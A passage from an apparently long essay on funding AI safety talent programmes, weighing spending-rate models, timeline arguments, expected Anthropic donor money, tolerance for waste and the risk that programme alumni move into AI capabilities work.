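Short timelines weaken the NIH warning further, because a glut of researchers in year six is not a reason to hold back now if AI takes over most research in three years. Freeman and Van Reenen also recommended favouring younger scientists because they have longer careers in which to use what they learn, but that advantage disappears if everyone has the same three years left. An experienced manager who can start next month is then worth more than a promising student, so it makes sense to pay for the manager before adding another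 place on a course.

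## Spending now compared with keeping the money

A donor who finds no manager worth hiring or course worth funding can invest the money and give it away later. For most causes this is a reasonable choice. At a return of 8% a year, $10 million becomes $12.6 million in three years, and good charities will probably still need the money then.

Money that is still in the bank when advanced AI arrives may buy little, because the decisive work might be over or the economy might have changed so much that a philanthropic fortune no longer matters. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that three years pass without it is only 51%, so a donor who waits that long can expect about $6.4 million of useful money, compared with $10 million if she spends now. If the yearly chance is 3%, she can expect $11.5 million by waiting. As a rough rule, waiting yields more useful money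 if the money's yearly growth rate is higher than the yearly chance that AI arrives.

Spending everything at once also has a drawback, because a field can use only so much money in one year. In their model of this choice, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer assume that doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% to the research it produces. On that assumption, $10 million spread evenly over five years produces about three times as much research as the same sum spent in one year, provided AI doesn't arrive before the five years are up.

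### A model of the best spending rate

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, is the most detailed attempt to weigh these two disadvantages against each other. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) In its model, a single funder controls all the money available for reducing AI risk. Each year she decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence, and keeps the rest invested.

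Research here means technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence means sway over how companies and governments develop AI. Talent programmes can add to both, since a trained engineer adds to research and a trained policy adviser adds to influence. With the inputs that Cook chose, three equations describe how money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change over time:

- **dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I**
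- **dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R**
- **dI/dt = c(t) · x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I**

The funder controls only x_R and x_I, her spending on research and influence. Her remaining money grows at the rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as it goes out of date. Influence halves every 2.8 years, because the companies a funder has influence over may fall behind. Having some influence makes it easier to gain more, but competition, c(t), makes influence more expensive. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.

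Research and influence together determine preparedness, S. Each can partly make up for a lack of the other. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve:

**Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))**

The curve is flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. S₀ is its midpoint and l sets its steepness. The funder then chooses the spending schedule that maximises

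**U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt**

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t. The last term discounts later success by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might happen first.

The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that AGI would have had a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022. The last column shows how much the best schedule raises U compared with spending 4% every year.

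| Difficulty | Median arrival of AGI | Best spending rate | Gain over 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2030 | about 25% | 37.6% |
| Easy | 2040 | about 18% | 18.4% |
| Easy | 2050 | about 15% | 11.8% |
| Medium | 2030 | about 30% | 39.3% |
| Medium | 2040 | about 12% | 14.9% |
| Medium | 2050 | about 10% | 12.0% |
| Hard | 2030 | about 35% | 12.3% |
| Hard | 2040 | about 8% | 5.85% |
| Hard | 2050 | 5–6.5% | 1.55% |

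Every rate in the table is higher than funders' actual spending rate at the time, which Cook and Corlouer put at 3% a year at most. Shorter timelines always raise the best rate. Greater difficulty raises it if AGI is likely by 2030 but lowers it if AGI is decades away, probably because of the S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard, a little extra preparedness hardly helps. A funder with decades can save until she has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with eight years can't wait that long.

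The gains are relative, so a gain of 14.9% would raise a 30% chance of success to about 34.5%, ignoring the discount. The version of the work on the Center's website gives a range of 15–50% in its summary and 18–40% further down, while the other published version gives 5–35% and 5–40%. Both contain the same nine figures, six of which are below 15%, so the lower ranges describe the results better. The nine figures are lower bounds, since the method may have missed better schedules, but that doesn't justify claiming a gain of at least 15% where the calculated gain is 1.55% or 5.85%.

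The highest rates also depend on the funder being fairly sure which row of the table applies. An extension from November 2022 varied nearly all the inputs at random and searched for a schedule that did well on average. The best constant rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

A second model in the same work is more relevant to talent programmes because it replaces money with capacity, which includes people, skills, knowledge and trust. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The funder can let it grow or use it up on work that helps immediately but loses half its value in about 17 months. With a median AGI arrival date of 2030, the best plan uses up 5–10% of capacity each year and leaves the rest to grow. This apparently strong support for field-building on short timelines depends on the 40% growth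 rate and on a very low probability of AGI in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer accept that giving those years more weight would increase the early use of capacity for direct work.

All these results depend on guesses. The main model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook took at least five minutes to choose each value, "sometimes no more". The model also leaves out research that other people pay for, which could make the funder's own spending matter less.

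Savings can disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. The model's figure for the funder's starting capital, $4 billion, was soon out of date. It was a share of the effective altruism movement's wealth, estimated at $32.3 billion. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after the model came out.

### Why another model recommends spending more slowly

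Michael Dickens had earlier built a simpler model and reached a more cautious answer. In it, a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. The donors don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If they have paid for enough research by the time it arrives, everyone survives and they can spend what is left on other good things. Otherwise, everyone dies and the remaining money is worthless.

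Dickens finds that if the median date for AGI is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't arrived. If it is a century away, the best rate is zero for the first 50 years. Dickens agrees with Cook and Corlouer that shorter timelines mean faster spending, but his rate never exceeds 5% a year.

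Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about the value of money left over after AGI. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well, so she gains nothing from having money afterwards, whereas Dickens's donors still value it. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, leftover money had no value, and the recommended share to spend each decade was much larger, in some conditions all of it. Cook and Corlouer's assumption suits a donor whose money is reserved for AI safety, while Dickens's suits a foundation that also pays for malaria prevention and expects to be able to do so after AGI.

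Three other assumptions push in the same direction:

- Dickens's donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so they lose little by leaving it late. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets much less for each dollar if she rushes.
- Dickens has nothing like influence, which fades within a few years and becomes more expensive the longer a funder waits.
- Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder's money initially grows by 20% a year, so she can spend heavily without running out. When they assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell.

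For talent programmes, the second point in the list matters less than the first. Funding takes most of a year to produce a useful researcher, even by the quickest common route, so the assumption that donors can buy research instantly is badly wrong. Correcting it would favour paying for training earlier.

Dickens also tried his model with people in place of money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that recruitment would increase its labour by 20% a year, and that the median arrival of AGI was 2050. In the model, the best strategy was to do nothing except build capacity until 2050. This shows how powerful compound growth is over a long period, but it has little bearing on short timelines, because at 20% a year a workforce grows about 95-fold in 25 years and only about twofold in four.

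Both models predate the current pace of AI progress. The shortest median AI timeline was about eight years in Cook and Corlouer's model and ten in Dickens's, both longer than today's short timelines. In both models, a shorter median timeline raised the best spending rate, so current timelines would probably give higher rates than the published ones.

Actual spending has risen as well. Cook and Corlouer assumed that Coefficient Giving had set aside a sixth of its capital for AI. A sixth of the $21 billion held by Moskovitz and his foundation is $3.5 billion. Coefficient Giving expects to give $1 billion or more for AI in 2026, and $1 billion is nearly 30% of that amount. Even if half of the $21 billion is for AI, the rate is nearly 10%. Some of the giving may come from other donors, but the complaint that the field's largest funder spends about 3% a year looks out of date.

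### Whether short timelines deserve the most attention

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, questions the argument that a donor who is unsure about timelines should plan for short ones because the danger is greater and fewer people will have prepared. "Leverage" here means how much good a donor or worker can do if a particular timeline turns out to be true, leaving aside how likely that timeline is.

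The note compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. According to the note, there is probably more risk left to reduce in the 2027 case, but a later date gives the field time to grow, train people and understand the problem. The date also affects how good the future would be without an AI takeover, and therefore how much preventing one is worth. A very fast transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power, while a very late one gives authoritarian governments more influence over the outcome.

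The note gives two estimates of the value of a future without a takeover, one from each author. Each estimate is the product of four probabilities, including the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power and the chance of avoiding other catastrophes. The value is 29% higher in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case on one estimate, and 54% higher on the other. On those figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

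Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start work today may well meet that standard, and should concentrate on short timelines. It doubts that funders can meet it, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully that quickly, and suggests that funders focus on dates nearer 2035. The probabilities behind this advice are weak evidence. Forethought calls some of them "illegible guesses" and says it could have reached a different answer on another day.

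A donor should also consider how likely each arrival date is. If she thinks advanced AI is twice as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2035, she should favour planning for 2035 only if her money would do more than twice as much good in that case.

Even a donor who accepts Forethought's advice needn't save her money until the 2030s. Some of the best preparation for 2035, such as training, takes years. If AI takes over research in 2035, a PhD student who starts in 2027 can contribute for several years, and outreach to university students becomes worthwhile again. Forethought's argument is therefore a better reason to fund slow routes into the field than to postpone funding. Forethought also gives donors and workers different advice, but a talent programme turns donors' money into labour. Money spent on an experienced engineer who can start within months buys the kind of labour that Forethought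 considers most useful on short timelines.

### The money coming from Anthropic

How much is lost by waiting also depends on what other donors will do. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), Jeff Kaufman argued for giving early because many Anthropic employees share the outlook of effective altruism and might soon be rich. Kaufman runs a project that looks for new disease outbreaks, and had found that expanding a programme takes time. He expected the organisations he most wanted to support would soon be short of capacity rather than money.

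Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and you have $200,000. Giving it all now brings this year's total to $1.2 million. Splitting it evenly gives the charity $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year. The $100,000 that could go to either year adds 9% to this year's budget but only 1% to next year's. If each doubling of the budget does the same amount of good, that $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as it would next year.

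The size of the advantage depends on how steeply funding increases. If others were going to give $2 million next year instead of $10 million, a donation this year would achieve less than twice as much as one next year. AI safety funding has already grown a great deal in 2026, so money is less scarce now than when Kaufman wrote. His argument also applies only to work that the new donors will want to fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that groups campaigning to pause AI are unlikely to receive much of the money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, refuses donations from AI company executives. Donors to such organisations have less reason to give before the Anthropic employees do.

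One reply is that a charity that can't use $10 million next year may not be able to use an extra $200,000 well this year either. It first needs to hire managers, finance staff and people who can judge grant applications, so that it can handle more money. Kaufman largely agrees, and says that donations that prepare organisations for further funding are especially valuable now. Because supervisors are scarce, this favours funding courses for research managers over more places for junior fellows.

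Kaufman named three risks: Anthropic might fail, its share offering might take a long time, or its employees might want to fund other causes. The first two now look much less likely. When he wrote, Anthropic was discussing a valuation of $300 billion, and a prediction market put the median date for its share offering at June 2027. Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion counting all the shares it may have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

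Donors still cannot spend most of the money in December 2026. The table shows the main sources and when donors could begin spending from each. The value of the Public Benefit Fund is calculated from the $1.5 trillion valuation.

| Source | Size | When the money becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the offer price | Limits on sales last up to 365 days, until November 2027 |
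| Other Anthropic staff | No total available | Up to 10% of holdings from the first day, most of the rest by about May 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares, about $75 billion | When Anthropic chooses |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion in late 2025 | It already makes grants |

The co-founders' figure comes from KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, which also reports that at least one of them plans to donate within weeks. The value of their pledge has changed quickly. It was about $38 billion at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price in October. The pledge would have been worth about $150 billion at the shares' first trading price of $111.50, and would be worth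 $56 billion if the shares fell to half the offer price.

Anthropic's filing describes the co-founders' pledge to give this money away as voluntary and revocable. Employees have a stronger incentive to give, because *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches some of their donations by as much as three to one. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express) notes that, unlike a private foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year.

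OpenAI's staff will have to wait longer to sell their shares on a public market. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it expected. The OpenAI Foundation can give without waiting for a share offering, but the $250 million it may spend on AI safety in 2026 is about 0.2% of what its stake was worth a year ago.

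How soon rich people will give, and to what, remains uncertain. David Callahan, who edits a publication on philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give little or nothing early on, partly because they are busy. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that the sense of peril around AI should make these donors act faster than earlier ones. Much of the money may go to global health, animal welfare or politics.

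These pledges make current spending look slow again. If the co-founders gave a sixth of their $112 billion to AI safety, they would give almost $19 billion. Adding the $3.5 billion estimated above for Moskovitz and his foundation gives a pool of about $22 billion, and $1 billion a year is under 5% of it. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder with ten times as much money should spend at a much higher rate. They also tried adding donors who arrive later, and doubted that this would change their advice much. But a programme can't pay staff with shares its donors are unable to sell, and signing a three-year lease is risky if the rent depends on a pledge the donor can withdraw.

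Existing funders can help by paying for managers and systems now and letting programmes expand in stages as the new donations arrive. After FTX collapsed, some organisations lost grants they had counted on. According to Transformer, a repeat is less likely with Anthropic because it has real products and revenue. Kaufman told Transformer that donations from legitimately earned shares wouldn't face the repayment demands that followed FTX's collapse. A fall in Anthropic's share price could still lead donors to cancel next year's grants.

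### Saving to buy AI labour

Paying for safety research might become a much better use of money if AI systems learn to do it, because a donor who has saved could then fund a vast number of AI researchers instead of training a few human ones. A foundation that hires people has to find each one, and the hundredth is usually worse than the first. Once an AI system can do a job, the foundation can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for. Forethought gives this as part of its reason for telling funders to concentrate on later dates.

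The plan needs several things to go right:

- AI must be good enough at safety research to be worth paying for, while people can still control it or have good reason to trust it.
- That period must last long enough to matter. Forethought expects little time of this kind if AI automates research by 2027, and more if progress is slower.
- Companies must be willing to sell access to their best systems, and there must be enough computing power to run them. Anthropic alone has commitments of $69.8 billion due within 12 months, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so a donor with $1 billion would be a small buyer.
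- Donors must be able to turn their savings into cash quickly. If the moment came in February 2027, most Anthropic staff still couldn't sell the bulk of their shares.

Cook and Corlouer considered a "fire alarm", a period of perhaps six months in which everyone knows AGI is about to arrive. Their main guess is that doubling the money spent on research in that period would speed up research by only 3.5%, because only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, would have the access they needed. Doubling the research stock built up beforehand would speed it up by 23%. These figures are a reason to train people early rather than save the money.

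Cheap AI labour could reverse that conclusion. If money could buy good research almost without limit, doubling the spending might nearly double the output. Cook and Corlouer say users can set higher returns if they expect capable AI tools during this period. The disagreement is therefore about whether skilled people or computing power will be scarcer at the end.

In the earlier two-year example, an additional year of human research cost $286,000 including salary. Suppose there is a 30% chance that donors get a useful period in which to buy AI research. Saving is then the better choice only if AI can do a year's worth of equally valuable work for less than about $86,000 (30% of $286,000). This rough comparison ignores investment returns.

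AI labour might well be that cheap, but then many others will buy it too. Suppose AI companies and governments run AI systems that do the work of 100,000 safety researchers. If each doubling of effort reduces the risk by the same amount, an extra year of one researcher's work would reduce the risk by only a hundredth as much as it would in a field of 1,000 people. A year of AI work would then have to cost less than about $860 for saving to be the better choice. If companies instead use nearly all of their AI labour to build more powerful systems, the safety field will remain small and the donor's savings will do much more to reduce the risk.

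If a funder saved money to spend on AI labour later, someone would still have to choose the research questions and check the results. This is one reason newcomers to the field may stay useful after AI overtakes them at research. Training people and saving for AI labour are therefore partly complementary, since a large fund without competent people to direct it could pay for many plausible but mistaken papers.

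Donors may do best to divide the work according to what they already own. Anthropic's founders will hold a lot of stock well into 2027 whatever anyone else does, and it will probably be worth most if AI becomes powerful soon. If the founders keep their pledge, that stock can serve as a reserve for buying AI labour. Another donor who saves $1 million would add less than 0.001% to a $112 billion reserve. Spent today, the same $1 million could pay several research managers for a year to train the people who will supervise that AI labour.

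## The argument that spending too little is the larger failure

A donor who has decided to spend now must still decide how much waste to accept. One argument for accepting a great deal has four steps:

1. A programme that proves unnecessary costs only its price.
2. A missing programme may cost far more, because people who could have helped to prevent a catastrophe never enter the field.
3. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which programmes will prove necessary.
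4. A funder should therefore pay for many programmes, even if much of the money visibly goes to waste.

Spending too much is easier to notice than spending too little, because people can count the empty seats on a course that nobody needed but have no way to count the engineers who stayed in advertising because no course existed.

### How much waste to accept

Shops face a similar choice when they order stock. Suppose a newspaper seller has to order copies before she knows how many customers will come. Each unsold copy costs her $1, and each customer she turns away costs her $9 in lost profit. She should keep ordering as long as the next copy has more than a 10% chance of selling, because a 10% chance of gaining $9 balances a 90% chance of losing $1.

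The same rule can illustrate the funder's problem. If a missing dollar does nine times as much harm as a wasted one, the funder should spend enough that the chance of the field needing more is only 10%. Suppose the field could make good use of anything between $50 million and $250 million for training, with every amount equally likely. The funder should then spend $230 million. She would overspend nine times out of ten, and across all cases she would waste $81 million on average and fall short by $1 million. If she spent $150 million, the middle of the range, her average waste and average shortfall would each be $25 million. If each missing dollar counts as a $9 loss, her expected loss would be $250 million instead of $90 million.

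Finding some waste is therefore weak evidence that a funder spent too much. But the nine-to-one ratio is invented, and the right amount to spend depends on it. If a missing dollar did only twice as much harm as a surplus one, she should spend about $183 million.

The earlier cost estimates give a rough idea of the ratio. Suppose a donor would pay up to $100,000, on top of salary, for an additional year of safety work. If AI arrives in five years and 20% of MATS fellows are additional, that year costs her $45,333, so each dollar buys work she values at about $2.20, provided the field has a use for the extra person. She should pay for the place only if the chance that the field has such a use is at least 45%. The table repeats the calculation for the other timelines.

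| AI arrives in | Value of work per dollar, if the field can use the person | Lowest chance of that at which she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $0.74 | Not worth paying even if certain |
| 5 years | $2.21 | 45% |
| 15 years | $7.11 | 14% |
| Mixed forecast | $3.24 | 31% |

On these figures, the argument is weakest when timelines are shortest, because a programme place then produces little work even if the field badly needs people. To reach a nine-to-one ratio on the two-year timeline, the donor would have to value an additional year of work at $1.36 million. She might do so if she thinks work just before advanced AI arrives is worth many times more than ordinary work, but her conclusion would then depend mostly on that belief.

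The stock-ordering rule also assumes that the seller orders only once. If she can get more copies at noon, she can order fewer at dawn. Funders can often start small and add more later too. MATS, for example, runs three cohorts a year and can enlarge the next one if graduates of the last find jobs quickly. A new programme takes longer to add. If it takes a year to set up, and its participants need ten more months to become useful, they will have only two months of useful work on a two-year timeline. A donor who expects AI that soon can still expand existing programmes, but founding new ones mostly makes sense if AI arrives later.

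### Failure by commission and by omission

Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, warned against doing too little in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022). The movement then had far more money than it knew how to spend. MacAskill wrote that it could fail by commission, such as by funding harmful projects or spending most of the money below a reasonable standard, or by omission, which meant being too unambitious to use the opportunities the money created. He thought that failure by omission is just as real, though people notice it much less, and that it "may be more likely".

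He recommended "judicious ambition". The ambitious part was to start projects that could absorb large sums, pay for things that save staff time, and try ideas instead of studying them at length. A large project may be worth funding even if it achieves less per dollar. Suppose one project spends $1 million and helps ten people into useful careers, while another spends $20 million and helps 100. The smaller project is twice as cost-effective but achieves a tenth as much. If it can't grow, a funder with plenty of money should pay for both.

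MacAskill also argued that funders should build the ability to spend large sums even if they might not use it. Building it takes time, so funders who wait until they need it may not have it in time. Those who build it early lose little if they later decide to spend slowly. He believed this despite being unusually sympathetic to saving money for later decades.

Being judicious meant keeping a high standard for grants, closing weaker projects, consulting other people about possible harm and avoiding needless extravagance. MacAskill worried that funding that was easy to get would keep mediocre projects going, because bad nonprofits don't go bankrupt the way unprofitable companies do. He praised No Lean Season, a development charity that shut down and published its reasons. A randomised trial had found less impact than the charity had hoped for, and it had also had to end its relationship with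 a partner. So his argument supports trying many programmes only if funders are also prepared to end some of them. Talent programmes have no comparable trials, so it is hard to know which ones to end.

Part of MacAskill's case for spending on outreach is weaker now. He estimated that effective altruism had raised more than $30 billion in potential funding for about $200 million, a return of 150 to 1. But an estimated $24 billion of that was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which was lost when FTX collapsed. Without it, the return was closer to 30 to 1. MacAskill had warned that FTX might crash, and he thought the return looked very good even without it. But a high return in potential donations doesn't show how much a fellowship achieves for safety research.

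### The record of slow spending

Coefficient Giving's history offers some evidence that a large funder can spend too little. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, a commenter estimated that it had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the previous year, less than 1% of the more than $20 billion it might eventually give away. Doubling that spending, as it planned to do for catastrophic risks as a whole, would still leave the share below 2%. The commenter thought this far too conservative for a funder that took short timelines seriously. Open Philanthropy replied that the main reason was a lack of staff. It was trying hard to hire but couldn't find enough qualified candidates for its AI roles.

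In March 2025, Berger went further and wrote that Open Philanthropy had been spending too slowly on technical AI safety research and was now "playing catchup". It had committed about $50 million to such projects in 2024. He gave two main reasons. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior people, and its search for someone to lead its technical grantmaking had failed. It had also been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and was then slow to recognise that more capable AI models were making such research more productive. Nobody at the organisation had clearly been in charge of information security for AI, although it had seen the subject's importance early on.

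This is good evidence that spending too little is a real danger, since few funders say publicly that they gave too little. But Berger was writing about research grants and security, not talent programmes. He also thought it was too early to tell how the faster spending would turn out. He left open whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI, and said this would depend largely on whether his staff could find good uses for the money quickly.

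Tolerating more waste can ease a shortage of grantmakers, though that shortage is a separate problem from excessive fear of waste. One commenter on the Open Philanthropy reply pointed out that each staff member could give away more money per hour. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the capacity-building team's 11 staff make up a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers. If about 33 people give away $1 billion in a year, each is responsible for $30 million, or roughly $17,000 per working hour. Spending ten more hours on a $500,000 grant would then delay about $170,000 of other grants. If those grants are equally good, the extra scrutiny is worthwhile only if it makes the $500,000 grant about a third better. A delay of a few months does little harm if timelines are long, but if they are short it uses up time that the grantees needed.

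*AI safety undervalues founders* says that grantmakers also limited the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately, and mentions an influential 2022 memo warning that mass recruitment would dilute the field's quality. The leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold each year, apparently without worrying about dilution. A company that doubles each year is eight times as large after three years, while technical AI safety, at the 21% annual growth McAleese estimated, would be less than twice as large.

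That comparison doesn't show that rapid growth would have been safe. A company can judge new staff partly by whether its products work and sell. A safety organisation gets much less feedback, so it may take longer to notice that its standards have fallen.

Programmes can also fail to start because nobody wants to found them. Bergal thinks many people who take jobs at established safety organisations could achieve more by founding or helping to build a training organisation. In the discussion of her essay, one commenter thought such people hesitated because field-building doesn't feel like a real career. The commenter proposed insurance that would pay $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if someone's project failed and they couldn't find another decent job. One person could receive at most $120,000 to $300,000. If most found work within six months, as the commenter expected of people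 able enough to qualify, most failures would cost no more than $30,000 each. That is less than the price of a MATS place, and the insurance would address the shortage of founders more directly than training another cohort of researchers would.

### How large the field should be

The claim that a lack of programmes does great harm assumes that the field is much too small. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Kidd estimated how large it should be. He assumed that making advanced AI safe would take as much work as the Apollo programme, which he put at 90,000 scientists and engineers for nine years, or 810,000 person-years. He also assumed that AI would make each safety researcher 30 times as productive and that they would have about three years. On those assumptions, the field needs 9,000 researchers, several times as many as it has.

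Buck Shlegeris thought the calculation was a bit too wacky to be informative. He doubted that the Apollo programme was a sensible measure of the work required, and thought Kidd had combined forecasts that were inconsistent with each other. The answer is also very sensitive to the inputs, since the field would need 27,000 researchers if AI made them only ten times as productive, but 2,700 if it made them 100 times as productive.

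Another commenter, Garrett Baker, objected that some research has to happen in order. If a problem needs four discoveries, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before, hiring ten times as many people won't solve it in three years. Anyone who estimates staffing needs by dividing the total work by the time available will therefore conclude that the field needs more people, even where better researchers or an earlier start would matter more.

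### Why large stakes don't settle the question

The argument also needs a limit, because a large enough catastrophe can seem to justify any expense. In the earlier illustration, one more person in a field of 2,000 lowered the risk by 1 in 140,000, saving about 57,000 lives in expectation. If a donor could otherwise save a life for $5,000, by the same reasoning she could pay $286 million for one more researcher. It would be foolish to pay that much, however large the catastrophe, when she could employ an experienced researcher for $150,000 a year.

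When a donor compares two ways of reducing the same risk, the size of the catastrophe multiplies the value of both, so the better one is whichever reduces the risk more per dollar. If existing organisations can't afford to hire good researchers who are looking for work, leaving those people unemployed is also a failure by omission. A donor who spends her whole budget on training for fear of doing too little may leave no money for something more useful, such as paying those researchers' salaries.

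Funders could reasonably stop paying for training when the next dollar would reduce the risk more if spent on research, security, policy work or a manager's salary. The total AI safety budget needs a similar limit. MacAskill pointed out that cash transfers to poor people, pandemic preparedness or computing power for the most safety-conscious AI companies could each have used up all the money effective altruists had. The FTX Future Fund rejected over 95% of the applications in its open call, even though it was trying to increase its giving as quickly as it could.

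Donors need to repeat the comparison as circumstances change. When Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in 2021, she split her time between technical grants and capacity-building, and came to think that the capacity-building team was achieving several times as much, perhaps ten times. By 2026 she still considered capacity-building badly underrated, but thought opportunities in technical research had improved significantly. Berger expected the returns to that research to keep rising for a few years, because researchers can now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on models capable enough to show it. Training may have become more valuable too, since it supplies researchers, but donors can't assume that the advantage Bergal saw in 2021 still exists.

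### When alumni join capabilities work

The argument so far assumes that a useless programme wastes only money. MacAskill himself rejected that assumption, noting that a company can usually do no worse than go bankrupt, whereas the harm a project can do while trying to do good is "basically unbounded".

The most obvious harm from talent programmes is that people may use their training to make AI more powerful. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) listed this among the criticisms of rapid growth that MATS took seriously, along with too few jobs for graduates and too many participants who are naive or defer too much to others. MATS said it would keep selecting people who mainly wanted to reduce catastrophic risk, because admitting others might speed up their contribution to capabilities work and would take places from people with better motives.

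The available figures suggest that most alumni stay in safety, but the exact ratio of safety to capabilities work is uncertain because two survey replies can change it greatly. Only one of the 72 alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey (1.4%) was working on capabilities, compared with 49% in alignment or control, a ratio of about 35 to 1 that leaves out independent researchers. An earlier version of the survey report put the capabilities share at 7%. Kidd explained that this figure wrongly included two people from a later cohort and two who replied after the survey had closed. If those two late replies counted, the share would be 3 of 74 (4.1%) and the ratio would fall to about 12 to 1. Kidd considers that misleading because the survey left out several other late replies too.

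A later reply on behalf of MATS, probably by Kidd, used data that follows alumni over time and gave a ratio of 8 alumni in safety work to 1 in capabilities. Combined with MATS's figure of 80% in safety work, this implies that about 10 of every 100 alumni work on capabilities and another 10 do something else. These figures depend on what counts as safety work. In the 2024 survey, people on the safety teams of AI companies generally described their work as alignment or control, though some also ticked capabilities. A critic who thinks that those teams mainly help their employers to sell more powerful AI would count them as working on capabilities.

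The harm from this depends on how much one more capabilities researcher matters. In the discussion of Bergal's essay, a commenter imagined a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS sent 500 people into each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter called an even split very pessimistic for MATS.

But an improved ratio doesn't guarantee lower risk, because the extra capabilities researchers may bring advanced AI closer. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, 5% more capabilities researchers would bring forward AI that was three years away by about seven weeks. The 1,500 safety researchers would still complete about 43% more work by then than 1,000 would have done in the full three years. But governments, for instance, would have seven weeks less to prepare. So the example supports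 the programme unless losing those seven weeks does more damage than the extra research prevents.

In its reply, MATS estimated that the programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, but it also considered a ratio of one to ten plausible. The one-to-ten ratio follows from the commenter's example if an equal percentage increase on each side matters equally, because one person adds 0.1% to a field of 1,000 but only 0.01% to a field of 10,000. The one-to-100 ratio requires a further reason to think that capabilities researchers make little difference, perhaps that progress depends more on computing power.

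A ratio of 8 to 1 would look excellent under either estimate, but it counts everyone who works in safety, including those who would have done so without MATS. If MATS led only 5 of every 100 fellows into safety work and 10 others into capabilities work, it has added twice as many people to capabilities as to safety. The next table makes that pessimistic assumption about the 10 and shows the cost of an additional year of safety work on the two-year timeline, after subtracting the harm from their capabilities work.

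| Harm from one capabilities researcher, compared with the good done by one safety researcher | Cost per year, 20% additional | Cost per year, 5% additional |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | about $137,000 | about $555,000 |
| One tenth | about $143,000 | $680,000 |
| Half | about $181,000 | no net benefit |
| Equal | $272,000 | net harm |

If either MATS estimate is right, the harm raises the cost only slightly for a programme that changes many careers. Moderate harm could cancel the whole benefit of a programme that changes few. Many of the 10 would probably have worked on capabilities anyway, so the true cost is probably lower than the table shows. A few might even do good there, because people who understand the risks may be more willing to change course when new evidence appears.

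Having too many graduates could make the problem worse. One commenter had heard MATS participants say, partly as a joke, that they would have to work on capabilities if they couldn't find safety jobs. If the share who find safety work fell from 80% to 50%, and half of the rest went into capabilities in both cases, the ratio of safety to capabilities workers would fall from 8:1 to 2:1. Surplus training places would then do harm as well as waste money, but the argument for accepting waste depends on their wasting only money.

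Timelines affect these harms differently. According to the notes to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, fast growth is a risk if there is plenty of time for careful research, and MATS's work became more important as timelines shortened. This argument seems right for damage that builds up slowly, such as declining standards, but it is less convincing for capabilities work, because someone who joins an AI company next year starts to speed up its progress at once.

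### Safety research that speeds up AI

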